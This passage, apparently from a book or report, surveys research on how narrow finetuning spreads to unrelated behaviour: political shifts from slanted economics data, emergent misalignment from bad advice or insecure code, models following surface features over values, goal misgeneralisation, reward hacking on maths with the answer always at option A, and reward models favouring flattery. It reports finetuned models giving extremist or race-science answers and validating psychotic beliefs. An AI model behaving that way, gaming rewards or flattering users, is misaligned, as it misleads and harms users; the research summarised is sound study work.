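| Food safety | 100 | Scientific, accurate in a wellness-magazine tone, pseudoscientific |
| Business and finance | 62 | Right-leaning, left-leaning, balanced |
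| Workplace policy | 50 | Progressive consultant |
| Food supplements | 50 | Marketing copy |

The economics answers are dry and academic. On the best tax base, the right-leaning answer stresses the costs of taxing capital and favors taxing consumption, while the left-leaning answer stresses how concentrated wealth is. Both positions are defensible, and the only factually wrong answers in any of the sets are the pseudoscientific ones about food. Neither tax answer mentions crime or race, and the researchers used keyword searches and manual checks to make sure that each set kept to its subject.

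They measured two things. Breadth is how many unrelated subjects the change reaches. For a question $p$ on subject $k$, a judge (GPT-4.1 again) scored several answers from each model from 0, for right-wing, to 1, for left-wing. The shift is the difference between the average scores:

$$\Delta_k(p) = \bar{s}_k(p, \text{finetuned}) - \bar{s}_k(p, \text{original})$$

A subject counts towards breadth if its average shift differs significantly from zero. Amplification is how much further finetuning moves the model than prompting does. To measure the effect of prompting, the researchers gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the training examples and told it to keep the same perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five random draws of examples.

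Right-leaning economics moved the model to the right in all ten main categories, and left-leaning economics moved it to the left in all ten, by about 0.2 on average in each direction. The table shows some of these shifts alongside those from prompting.

| Subject of the questions | Right-leaning, finetuned | Right-leaning, prompted | Left-leaning, finetuned | Left-leaning, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
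| Economics (new questions) | −0.26 | −0.21 | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Criminal justice | −0.28 | +0.07 | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Environment | −0.32 | −0.08 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Health and medicine | −0.13 | 0.00 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| Cultural taste | −0.14 | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.14 |

Five examples in a prompt reproduced most of the shift on economics itself. On other subjects, prompting reproduced most of the leftward shift but almost none of the rightward one, and on criminal justice the right-leaning examples moved the model slightly to the left. Graham and colleagues recommend prompting as an easy way to preview what finetuning will do, but in these results a developer who relied on it would have missed most of the effect of right-leaning data. Under the author account, a possible reason for the asymmetry is that GPT-4.1 already leans somewhat left, so it starts out treating a left-leaning author as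 more probable and needs less evidence to infer one.

### Extreme answers and what the controls show

The researchers also tested for extreme views, using 85 prompts written to draw out hard-right views and 85 written to draw out hard-left ones. The judge scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1. Because many of these prompts push the model towards an extreme answer, they separately asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", most of them about ethnic or social groups. They asked each question 20 times.

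| Finetuning data | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts | Extreme answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Right-leaning economics, assistant tone | 0.29 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Right-coded music | 0.65 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Left-coded music | 0.28 | 0.40 | 6% |
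| Pseudoscientific food safety | 0.63 | 0.60 | 69% |

Some of the extreme answers claimed that ethnic groups differ in inherited intelligence, and some from left-coded models expressed openness to political violence. On the open questions, the model with right-leaning economics gave extreme answers 28% of the time, but the 95% interval is wide (7% to 48%) because the rate varied greatly between questions. The rates for left-coded data are low partly because of the choice of questions, since hard-left extremism is less likely to show up in an opinion about an ethnic group.

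The balanced economics set, used as a control, makes the scores on leading prompts harder to interpret. It raised the hard-right score to 0.28, the same as right-leaning economics did. When the researchers repeated the hard-right test with five answers per prompt instead of three, the model trained on right-leaning economics scored higher (0.40) than the one trained on balanced economics (0.29), and the original model scored 0.14. Right-leaning economics also raised the score on hard-left prompts. So some of the change is probably a greater willingness to argue whatever case a prompt asks for, particularly in academic prose. The open questions are better evidence of a change in views, because they don't invite extreme answers and the model trained on balanced economics gave none.

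Rewriting the economics answers in the friendly tone of a typical chatbot, without changing their content, weakened the effect. Extreme answers to open questions fell from 28% to 2%, and the shifts on other subjects shrank too. This fits the author account, because a chatbot's tone is evidence that the usual assistant wrote the answers. But the same change of tone did not reduce extreme answers with the classical-music set, where they went from 7% to 12%.

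Another control used 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. The political finetunes barely changed the scores on these questions, so the judge wasn't simply reacting to finetuning itself. But on a scale from rigorous to credulous, the food-safety finetunes moved answers about hobbies by 0.27 when the training data was accurate answers in a wellness tone, and by 0.59 when it was pseudoscience. Opinions about hobbies leave little room for unscientific claims, so the scale must partly measure tone. In a more practical test, users described dangerous beliefs and plans, such as stopping insulin. The original model scored 0.74 for pushing back. The score fell to 0.10 after training on pseudoscience and to 0.58 after training on the accurate wellness-style answers.

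Some results suggest that the models inferred what kind of person wrote their training examples. The model trained on right-leaning economics engaged with race science when a question sounded academic, but it resisted conspiracy theories. The pseudoscience model agreed with almost any challenge to mainstream opinion, whether from the left or the right. An inferred author is a much weaker explanation for how models chose between paths at a fork. Right-trained models became slightly more likely to choose the right-hand path, and left-trained models the left-hand one. After training on academic economics, they chose right 49% and 36% of the time, respectively, compared with 44.5% originally. A conservative author would have no obvious reason to prefer the right-hand path, so the models seem to have learned an association between words as well as a kind of person.

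The main shifts don't depend on the judge. On 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls, the original model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' by 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. Right-leaning economics cut the gap to 0.008, left-leaning economics raised it to 0.072, and right-coded music reversed it to −0.058. The effect was smaller in Gemma 3, where the average shift was −0.04 for right-leaning economics and +0.09 for left-leaning. The balanced set moved Gemma 3 further right than the right-leaning set did, by 0.06, although the three sets fell in the expected order on a forced-choice test. So "balanced" economics isn't politically neutral for these models, and comparing the left- and right-leaning sets is the fairest way to measure the slant's effect.

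Mixing in an equal number of ordinary assistant examples removed about half of the leftward shift and most of the rightward one. Developers who check only general ability would miss these shifts, because accuracy on a standard set of maths problems stayed within one percentage point of the original for every model except the one trained on pseudoscience.

### Sports teams

If models infer what an author is like from small hints, training them to name a favourite sports team might be enough to change their politics. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, finetuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, one on 99 examples naming teams from the American South and the other on 98 examples naming teams from coastal states. Every example asked for the model's favourite team and gave only the team's name as the answer. Terry predicted that the Southern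 copy would become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

Both finetuned copies changed in much the same way. Terry asked nine questions, such as how much the model supported gay marriage on a scale from 0 to 9, and recorded the probability of each number. The original model put over 95% of its probability on one number for eight of the nine questions, while the copies spread theirs more widely. Both copies supported gun rights and abortion more than the original did. They often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0, where the original gave 5, and occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1, where the original gave 9. Neither copy leaned clearly liberal or conservative.

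Terry then asked the models to explain their most unusual ratings. Some explanations were coherent, but others contradicted the rating or made no sense. After rating gay marriage 1, the Southern copy once called marriage equality a basic human right. The coastal copy explained a rating on abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Terry suggests that the copies may have learned to express opinions where the original tended to stay neutral, or may have lost some of their ability to answer consistently.

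The data probably explains much of the difference from the economics results. An economics answer contains about 150 words of argument, while a team's name is weak evidence of someone's politics, since every team has fans from both parties. If each Southern team were 2% more likely to be a conservative's favourite than a liberal's, 99 of them would multiply the odds that the fan is conservative by only about 7. The paper also doesn't specify whether the coastal set left out Southern states with a coastline, such as Florida. A person normally has one favourite team, so a model given 99 different answers to the same question can do no better than spread its probability among them. If that effect carried over to other questions, it would produce the wider spread of ratings that Terry found in both copies.

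The right-coded music answers also express tastes, but Graham and colleagues wrote them to convey a conservative, working-class American. One recommends older songs for children partly because the lyrics aren't filthy. The result shows that a model can pick up politics from cultural cues of that kind, but it leaves open whether liking country music is enough, and whether the model learned the taste or the values that came with it.

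The two studies also used different models and training settings. Terry trained on answers a few words long, with a learning rate 20 times the one Graham and colleagues used for Gemma, which could explain some of the incoherence. Graham and colleagues tested hundreds of prompts and had a judge read full answers, while Terry relied on nine single-digit ratings, which can't show whether a model has a new opinion or is confused. Terry also had no neutral comparison, such as a copy trained to name teams from all over the country. If such a copy had changed in the same way, the teams' region would not have been the cause.

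### Is there an author inside the model?

Narrow finetuning leaves traces inside a model that researchers can read afterwards, but the author account also requires something that was in the model before finetuning. Nadaf looked for it in the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The model processed the same answers twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the model's internal numbers came from the description of the speaker. The differences pointed in similar directions across four unrelated subjects, including code.

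Nadaf then finetuned the model on bad advice while blocking those directions. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, with no finetuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is good evidence that finetuning uses an existing representation of character. However, the blocked model also failed to learn the bad advice, so the intervention may have removed its ability to play any reckless character. Nadaf also couldn't reproduce the original contrast in this model. Insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the same code with an educational purpose did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. This counts against the author account, because the contrast was the main reason to think that intent matters.

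Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about an assistant's psychology much as one would about a person's. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think this goes too far. They used models' internal numbers from before the harmful training to measure how similar 822 user prompts were to the harmful training examples. After finetuning, the models gave more harmful answers to the more similar prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. This pattern did not appear consistently when the researchers instead instructed a model to be evil. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average when they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content.

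The correlation looks stronger than it would for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported results from the layer of each model that worked best. Still, the results count against the simplest version of the author account, in which the model writes as a different person in every context. They are compatible with a version in which the model is more likely to write as the new author when a question resembles the training examples.

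The kind of resemblance matters too. Askin and colleagues finetuned models on harmful examples from three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks. A model trained to give bad medical advice was likely to give bad financial advice, but less likely to write a bad summary. Graham and colleagues trained and tested their models mostly on questions and answers, so their results may overstate how much those models would change when summarising a report.

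Even the length of the examples can matter. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to realign a misaligned model and protect it from further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

These complications don't make the spread unpredictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, finetuned five models in many ways and compared how often each behaved badly on the training subject ($p_{\text{in}}$) and on another subject ($p_{\text{out}}$). For each pair of subjects, the results fell close to a single line:

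$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, while $\alpha$ sets the height of the line and $\beta$ sets its slope. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the line, so bad behaviour spread less only if the models also learned less of it. Restricting training to the last few layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice, but not for flattery. When the researchers used the line to predict a model they had left out of the fit, it typically explained about two-thirds of the variation in unsafe answers.

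Each line applies to one pair of subjects, so a developer has to decide in advance which other subjects to test. Graham and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their work, which can't detect a shift on a subject outside their categories.

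## Do models learn the value behind a choice or a surface feature?

A patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, even when it means waiting longer for an appointment. These doctors all happen to practise family medicine. If an AI assistant infers from these choices that the patient wants to understand the options and decide, it will suggest anyone who explains well for a new problem, including specialists. But it may suggest a family doctor who doesn't explain the options if it infers that the patient just likes family doctors.

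Both conclusions fit every choice so far, and more choices of the same kind wouldn't show which is right. The patient's record includes no specialist who explains well and no family doctor who doesn't, so it has a support gap where the two conclusions predict different choices. The example comes from *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which tests what language models conclude in such cases.

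### Pairing a value with a feature, then separating them

The benchmark uses 11 values. Six are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as doing no harm. The other five, such as tradition, come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. The benchmark pairs these values with surface features of AI tools, such as formal or informal address. In one test, a user chooses between AI legal assistants.

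| Stage | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Avoids harm, gives frequent updates (always chosen) | Corrects past errors, gives few updates |
| Test question | Avoids harm, gives few updates | Corrects past errors, gives frequent updates |

The model reads 5, 20 or 40 examples (the results section has 4 instead of 5) and then predicts the user's choice in the test question. Picking the first option means it followed the value, and picking the second means it followed the feature. The researchers made 400 combinations of values, features and settings, and used ten test questions for each combination at each number of examples, for a total of 12,000 questions.

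Nine models followed the value in 30% of their answers, compared with 50% for random guessing. The table gives each model's rate and the results of two other prompts that the researchers tried on a smaller sample.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to follow the user's values | Told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 44% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 37% | 30% |
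| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 30% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 38% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 29% | 20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 28% | 23% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 36% | 30% |

Larger models did no better. The smaller model followed the value more often in three of five comparisons within a model family. The number of examples hardly mattered either. Models followed the value 31% of the time with the fewest examples and 30% with either 20 or 40. Explicitly telling the models to go by the user's underlying values raised the average only to 33%. Reasoning step by step lowered it to 25%, and the models' written reasons often mentioned the surface features.

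Crowdworkers checked the materials in three ways. They rated whether each contrast reflected a shallow preference or a deep value, and for the final set of features their non-neutral ratings matched the researchers' labels 91% of the time. When told which value a user preferred, they picked the option expressing it in 91% of trials. They also matched options to the intended combinations of value and feature with 98% accuracy. But none of them had to infer the reason for a series of choices, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 30%. Models did about as well as people on the second and third checks, so they can recognise these values when told what to look for.

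### Is following the feature a mistake?

Under Bayes' rule, as in the previous chapter's case of the conservative economist, an example shifts the odds between two explanations only if it is more probable under one than the other. Here each choice is equally probable whether the user cares about the value or the feature, so the odds never change. That would explain why 40 examples were no better than five. The benchmark measures which explanation models favor when the examples fit both equally well, and Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest viewing it as a test of such built-in leanings.

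Assuming that the feature matters isn't obviously wrong, since the models had to predict what a user would choose, not what would be good for the user. Someone shopping for legal software could easily care more about how often it interrupts than about whether it focuses on preventing or fixing errors. The materials also make the features easier to spot than the values, because the instructions for writing the options banned naming the values but not naming the features. In the paper's sample test, every option contains some form of "update" or "feedback", while the wording for avoiding harm varies.

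A model that scores 30% may assign a higher or lower probability than that to the value being the user's reason. If a model assigned the surface feature a slightly higher probability than the value, and always chose the more probable reason, it would score zero.

The result with the explicit instruction is harder to dismiss, because the models had been told to prioritize values and still followed them only a third of the time. They may not have identified which value the examples expressed, or may have treated a wish for frequent updates as a value in itself. People might have the same trouble, but the study didn't give them this task.

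The benchmark also tests only learning from examples in a prompt, which doesn't change the model itself. Its newest models date from April 2025, and no one seems to have published a rerun on models from 2026. Several years earlier, researchers had begun to study the separate question of whether training has the same problem.

### When training leaves two goals open

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from rewards. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because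 the agent keeps its skills in the new levels but pursues the wrong goal. The reward was correct in every training level, but going right had always earned it as well as going for the coin did.

An agent can also pick up a coin by accident, which makes the failure easy to miss. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.5%.

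When two features coincide, the one an agent learns to follow depends on the learner and the setting. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, and shape tended to matter more than colour. Agents that learned two goals in turn also kept some of their preference for the first.

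Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, produced the same failure in language models. They rewarded models for solving multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about the same as guessing. A copy trained on shuffled options got 67% right. The model trained with the answer always at A still retained some of its maths ability. In 29% to 43% of its answers, depending on how the researchers checked, its reasoning supported the correct answer but it chose a wrong option, usually A.

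This is clearer evidence of a failure than the 30% in the Deep Value Benchmark, because a maths problem has a correct answer wherever it appears on the list. But some models were much more susceptible than others. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, while Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%.

A learned preference for an answer's position can also look like a bad value. In one moral dilemma, the Qwen2.5-1.5B copy trained on option A chose a harmful act over honest work in 84% of samples when the harmful act was option A, but never when it was option B. A tester who only tried the harmful act as option A might have concluded that maths training had given the model bad values.

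Earlier training can determine which explanation a model learns from later examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that gave different reasons for the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents explained these tastes by affordability, and the other's by a liking for American things. The study then trained both copies on identical examples of the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the affordability copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and fashion, while the other copy took more pro-American political positions. In terms of Bayes' rule, the documents changed the prior odds of the two explanations.

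This influence may not last through the full training of a modern model. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training on documents about badly behaved AI tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning. OpenAI's test didn't involve examples with two possible explanations, so it is only indirect evidence about the cheese result.

Finetuning can teach a value when the examples are varied enough. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained separate copies of four models on 4,000 preference pairs for each of 49 values. In new situations where two values conflicted, the copies consistently favoured the one they had been trained on. The pairs came from six existing datasets, so no single surface feature is likely to have coincided with the value throughout. Training on one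 value also affected others, and the similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted these effects (a correlation of 0.05). A measure based on the models' internal numbers predicted them better (0.45).

### When length, lists or agreement pass for quality

Post-training preference data has a milder version of the same ambiguity. If the answers that raters prefer also tend to be longer or neater, a reward model can learn to score length or neatness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 answer pairs from Skywork, a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list format, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

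The researchers tested what reward models had learned from this data by rewriting answers to add one feature at a time, keeping the rest as similar as possible. They compared four reward models' choices with people's. Averaged over five features (length, list format, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness), the correlation between adding the feature and an answer being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. A slight imbalance in the data can therefore become a much stronger preference in the model. However, the added features were sometimes blatant, and people may dislike obvious padding more than the padding in ordinary answers.

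Some features also mislead reward models more than others. The models' choices differed from most people's on over half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, but on only about 15% of those that tested lists. People like lists too, so a reward model that scores them highly isn't necessarily wrong.

Models may learn to agree with users partly because raters prefer agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that if raters favour agreement, the learned reward will favour it too, and that training can then amplify it. Using language models as raters may strengthen this bias. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more flattering answer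 in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%.

### How many separating examples does it take?

Only cases in which the value and the feature favor different choices can separate the two explanations. For the patient, that could be a choice between a heart specialist who explains everything and a family doctor who rushes. Suppose the assistant starts out 70% confident that the patient simply likes family doctors and 30% confident that explanations matter, and that patients act on their real reason 90% of the time. Forty more choices of the original kind would leave these probabilities unchanged, because both explanations predict them equally well. If the patient picks the specialist, the odds that explanations matter are multiplied by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and their probability rises from 30% to 79%. A second such choice raises it to 97%.

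Training takes more than two examples that separate the value from the surface feature, but they can be a small share of the total. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, though 2% of the 100,000 levels used in CoinRun would still be 2,000. These examples don't have to cover every situation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

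Language models can pick up an unintended rule from very few examples, and counterexamples can weaken it. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced one such rule in Tülu 3, an open model, to about 250 of its roughly 940,000 finetuning examples. Those examples taught the model to reject questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, but it then also denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. Adding questions of the same form about real inventions, with correct answers, reduced these errors, and the retrained models still rejected over 90% of the false premises.

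The extra examples have to show both when a feature matters and when it doesn't. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on pairs in which the worse answer had the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but only 3 for length. It rose by about 5 points for lists and 4 for agreeing with the user, because the retrained models penalized these features more than people did. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds that correcting for length alone can push a model towards related features, such as agreeing with the user or sounding confident, so the examples may need to vary several features at once.

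Later training on examples that separate the value from the surface feature doesn't always stop a model from relying on the feature. Mishra and colleagues trained their models for 200 more steps on maths problems with shuffled options. Some recovered almost completely, but two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B copies still chose option A about 84% of the time on 50 questions from other subjects. A developer who retested the models only on maths could miss this remaining bias.

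Developers also have to notice a feature before they can vary it. About 85% of the uses of "elucidate" in Tülu 3's training data came from a single programming dataset, and the model sometimes answered formally worded questions with code that users hadn't requested. Someone checking only the programming examples would have missed the problem, which was that the training data had few similarly formal questions about other subjects.

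## How can the gaps be detected?

How much investigators can learn depends on what the developer releases. If they have the training text, they can count what it covers, and if they also have the model, they can try to predict what it will learn from the text. If they have two versions of a model, they can compare the internal numbers. For most commercial models, outsiders can see only the answers.

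### Counting what the text covers

An auditor who wants to know whether a corpus covers a group can read a random sample of it. Suppose none of 3,000 documents concerns the group. If the group's share of the corpus is $p$, the probability of finding nothing in $n$ documents is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

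If an auditor checks a random sample of 3,000 documents and finds no examples of a group, the auditor can be 95% confident that the group makes up less than 0.1% of the data. This limit comes from the rule of three, which divides three by the sample size.

A share of 0.1% can still be a lot of text. The open web corpora FineWeb and FineWeb-2 together hold 30.9 billion documents, and 0.1% of them is about 31 million. To show that fewer than 1,000 documents concern the group, the auditor would have to draw about 93 million and find none about the group.

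Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *FineWeb-CLaR* when they estimated how much text the two corpora have on 14 cultural topics in each region of the world. An early version of the analysis used only about a fiftieth of the English text, and the whole Caribbean seemed to be a blind spot. In the full data, each of the 266 combinations of region and topic had at least 50 documents.

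Fifty documents rule out a complete absence, but a model probably doesn't learn much from them. An adequate number of documents can also come from very few sources. Among the combinations of language and country that the team studied more closely, 34% had more than half of their documents from one website. In 83 combinations, every document came from a single site, typically a multilingual portal or a machine-translated content farm.

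The labels behind these counts are rough too. The team inferred regions from web addresses. This worked for only 26% of documents, and a web address doesn't show where an author lives. The final topic labels matched the consensus of two human readers 22% of the time, although the readers often disagreed with each other.

Like the filter audits, counts of mentions can't separate writing about a group from writing by its members. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) point out in *Large language models that replace human participants* that authors rarely state their identity. Text that names a group is therefore often an outsider's description of it. Wang and colleagues asked 3,200 Americans to answer questions either as themselves or as a member of a group they didn't belong to. They then checked which set of answers four language models resembled when playing the same groups.

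In one question, the models were asked what it is like to belong to the group. When they played a person with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. For White people, this happened in 23 of 24, perhaps because White Americans seldom mention their own race and other people mention it more. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 dwelt on not being able to see pictures of the border. The models date from 2023, and the effect didn't appear when they judged whether a message was offensive. Still, a corpus could contain a million documents about blind people and very few by them, and counting mentions would not reveal that gap.

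Some website authors describe themselves on "about" pages, and *AboutMe* (Lucy et al., 2024) used these descriptions to study data filters. The study left out race and gender because people state them less often on these pages. The method therefore works best for traits people often state, such as their occupation.

### Predicting what a dataset will teach

A developer usually wants to know what a model will learn from a dataset, which a count can't show. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a 2026 study from the research training programme MATS, tried to predict how post-training data would change a model's values. It used the seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 because the model and its data are public at every stage.

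The study's test has 43,960 user queries, each of which forces an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as playfulness and sensitivity about mental health. A judge model compares Olmo's response with example answers that range from strongly opposing each value to strongly favouring it. The value that Olmo favours more wins the match-up, and the researchers turn the wins into a score $s$ for each value:

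$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

A value that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of their match-ups. The scores are relative, so they show which values Olmo prioritizes over others but not how strongly it holds any of them.

Olmo's ranking changed most during supervised finetuning on example conversations and during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning changed it least, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that software could check. Finetuning moved Olmo towards values that the researchers describe as safe, such as responsiveness to trauma. DPO then moved it back towards other values, such as luxury and sexual freedom, although nobody designed the data to make Olmo less safe. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3 kept its political leanings through later training,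 so some values seem to change much more than others.

Refusal is a serious confounder in this test. For some values, such as respect for intellectual property, the answers that most strongly favour the value are usually refusals, so a model that refuses more often appears to hold all of these values more strongly. Among the commercial models to which earlier researchers had given the same test, Claude models' value rankings correlated positively with refusal, while those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had a strong negative correlation with it. The MATS researchers wrote a second version of the test without refusals. Changes in value scores still correlated with refusal in that version, though less strongly, which suggests that a general tendency towards caution affects many values at once.

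To predict the changes, the researchers represented each training example $d$ as a direction $u_d$, meaning the way it should push the model. They represented each value $v$ as another direction, $w_v$, based on answers that express it. The prediction is the average overlap between the two:

$$\hat{\Delta}_v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} u_d \cdot w_v$$

They tried three ways of finding $u_d$. The first used gradients, which show how to change the model's internal numbers to make the training answer more probable. The second used activations, which are the internal numbers themselves, and compared those for the training answer with those for the model's own answer. In DPO, it compared the activations for the better and worse answers instead. The third used text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning that a separate model produces without using any information from Olmo.

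Most predictions were better than chance. Embeddings worked better for supervised finetuning and activations for DPO. A dataset of buggy code made some safety-related values fall. Embeddings gave no useful prediction in this case, since the text looks like ordinary programming, but activations gave a moderate correlation.

Using 1% of a dataset produced similar predictions, so the method takes little compute. The result also implies that the values were spread throughout the dataset. A small sample would be much less reliable for predicting what a model learns from only a few examples. A 1% sample of Tülu 3's finetuning data, for instance, would contain only two or three of the examples that trained it to reject false premises.

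The method predicts which values will rise relative to others, but not how far, and it can get the direction wrong. In one harmlessness preference dataset, the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that Olmo would become safer. Olmo became less safe, because even the preferred answers were less safe than what it would have written itself. The researchers call their results somewhat inconclusive, and part of the method's success may come from predicting only whether the model would refuse more or less.

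*From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result on a narrower question, how to detect hidden biases in training data, such as one towards pandas. Searches for keywords and related meanings found nothing. A method based on the model's internals predicted a rate of 23% for the panda bias in Qwen2.5-32B, but the rate after training was 63%. The method took about a tenth to a quarter of the computing time of finetuning, though the investigator has to know which bias to test for.

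Nadaf also made forecasts from an untrained model, and these correlated at about 0.8 with how far finetuning later moved its answers on different groups of test items. The forecasts show which items will move but not which of several datasets would move them, so they don't help a developer choose between datasets. Developers can also preview the effects with less computation by putting a few training examples in a prompt, but in Graham and colleagues' experiments this missed most of the rightward shift.

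### Finding the examples behind a behaviour

Data attribution scores every training example by how much it contributed to something a model has already done. For instance, after DPO, Olmo had learned to validate a user's psychotic beliefs. The MATS researchers scored the DPO examples and found that the most influential one favoured complying over refusing. A developer could remove such examples and retrain.

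But the same calculation found the example that pushed hardest the other way, towards refusing. Every behaviour has a most influential example, so finding it doesn't explain why the examples on that side outweighed the rest. Prediction estimates the effect of the whole dataset, and a developer can check the estimate by training the model. Attribution is also limited as a way to detect gaps, because someone must notice the bad behaviour first and because it can't trace that behaviour to missing text.

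### Comparing two versions of a model

Companies often release a finetuned model without the data behind it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show that the subject of the data may still be easy to recover if the original model is available. They ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

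$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{finetuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\right)$$

The web texts were unrelated to the finetuning, but when the researchers translated the difference into words, 20% to 80% of the top results were relevant to the finetuning subject. They also added an enlarged version of the difference to the model's activations while it wrote. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on false facts about cakes then began describing how to bake a cake.

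The researchers then gave these clues to GPT-5 and had it guess what 33 finetuned models had learned. With the clues and up to five questions to each pair of models, it got the broad idea for 91% of them. Without the clues and with up to 50 questions, it got the broad idea for 39%. Only 30% of its guesses with the clues were good on the details. For models trained on bad medical advice, a guess counted as a success if it identified either the subject or the bad advice. The method is therefore good at revealing what a model was trained on, but less reliable at showing how its values changed. If a model were finetuned on right-leaning economics, the method would probably detect the economics but might miss a change in the model's views on race.

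Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by leaning towards cakes all the time, even before it has read the prompt. To check this, they took the part of the finetuned model's activations that carried the trace and replaced it with the matching part from the original model. Predictions got worse on the finetuning data, and in two of three models they improved on ordinary text.

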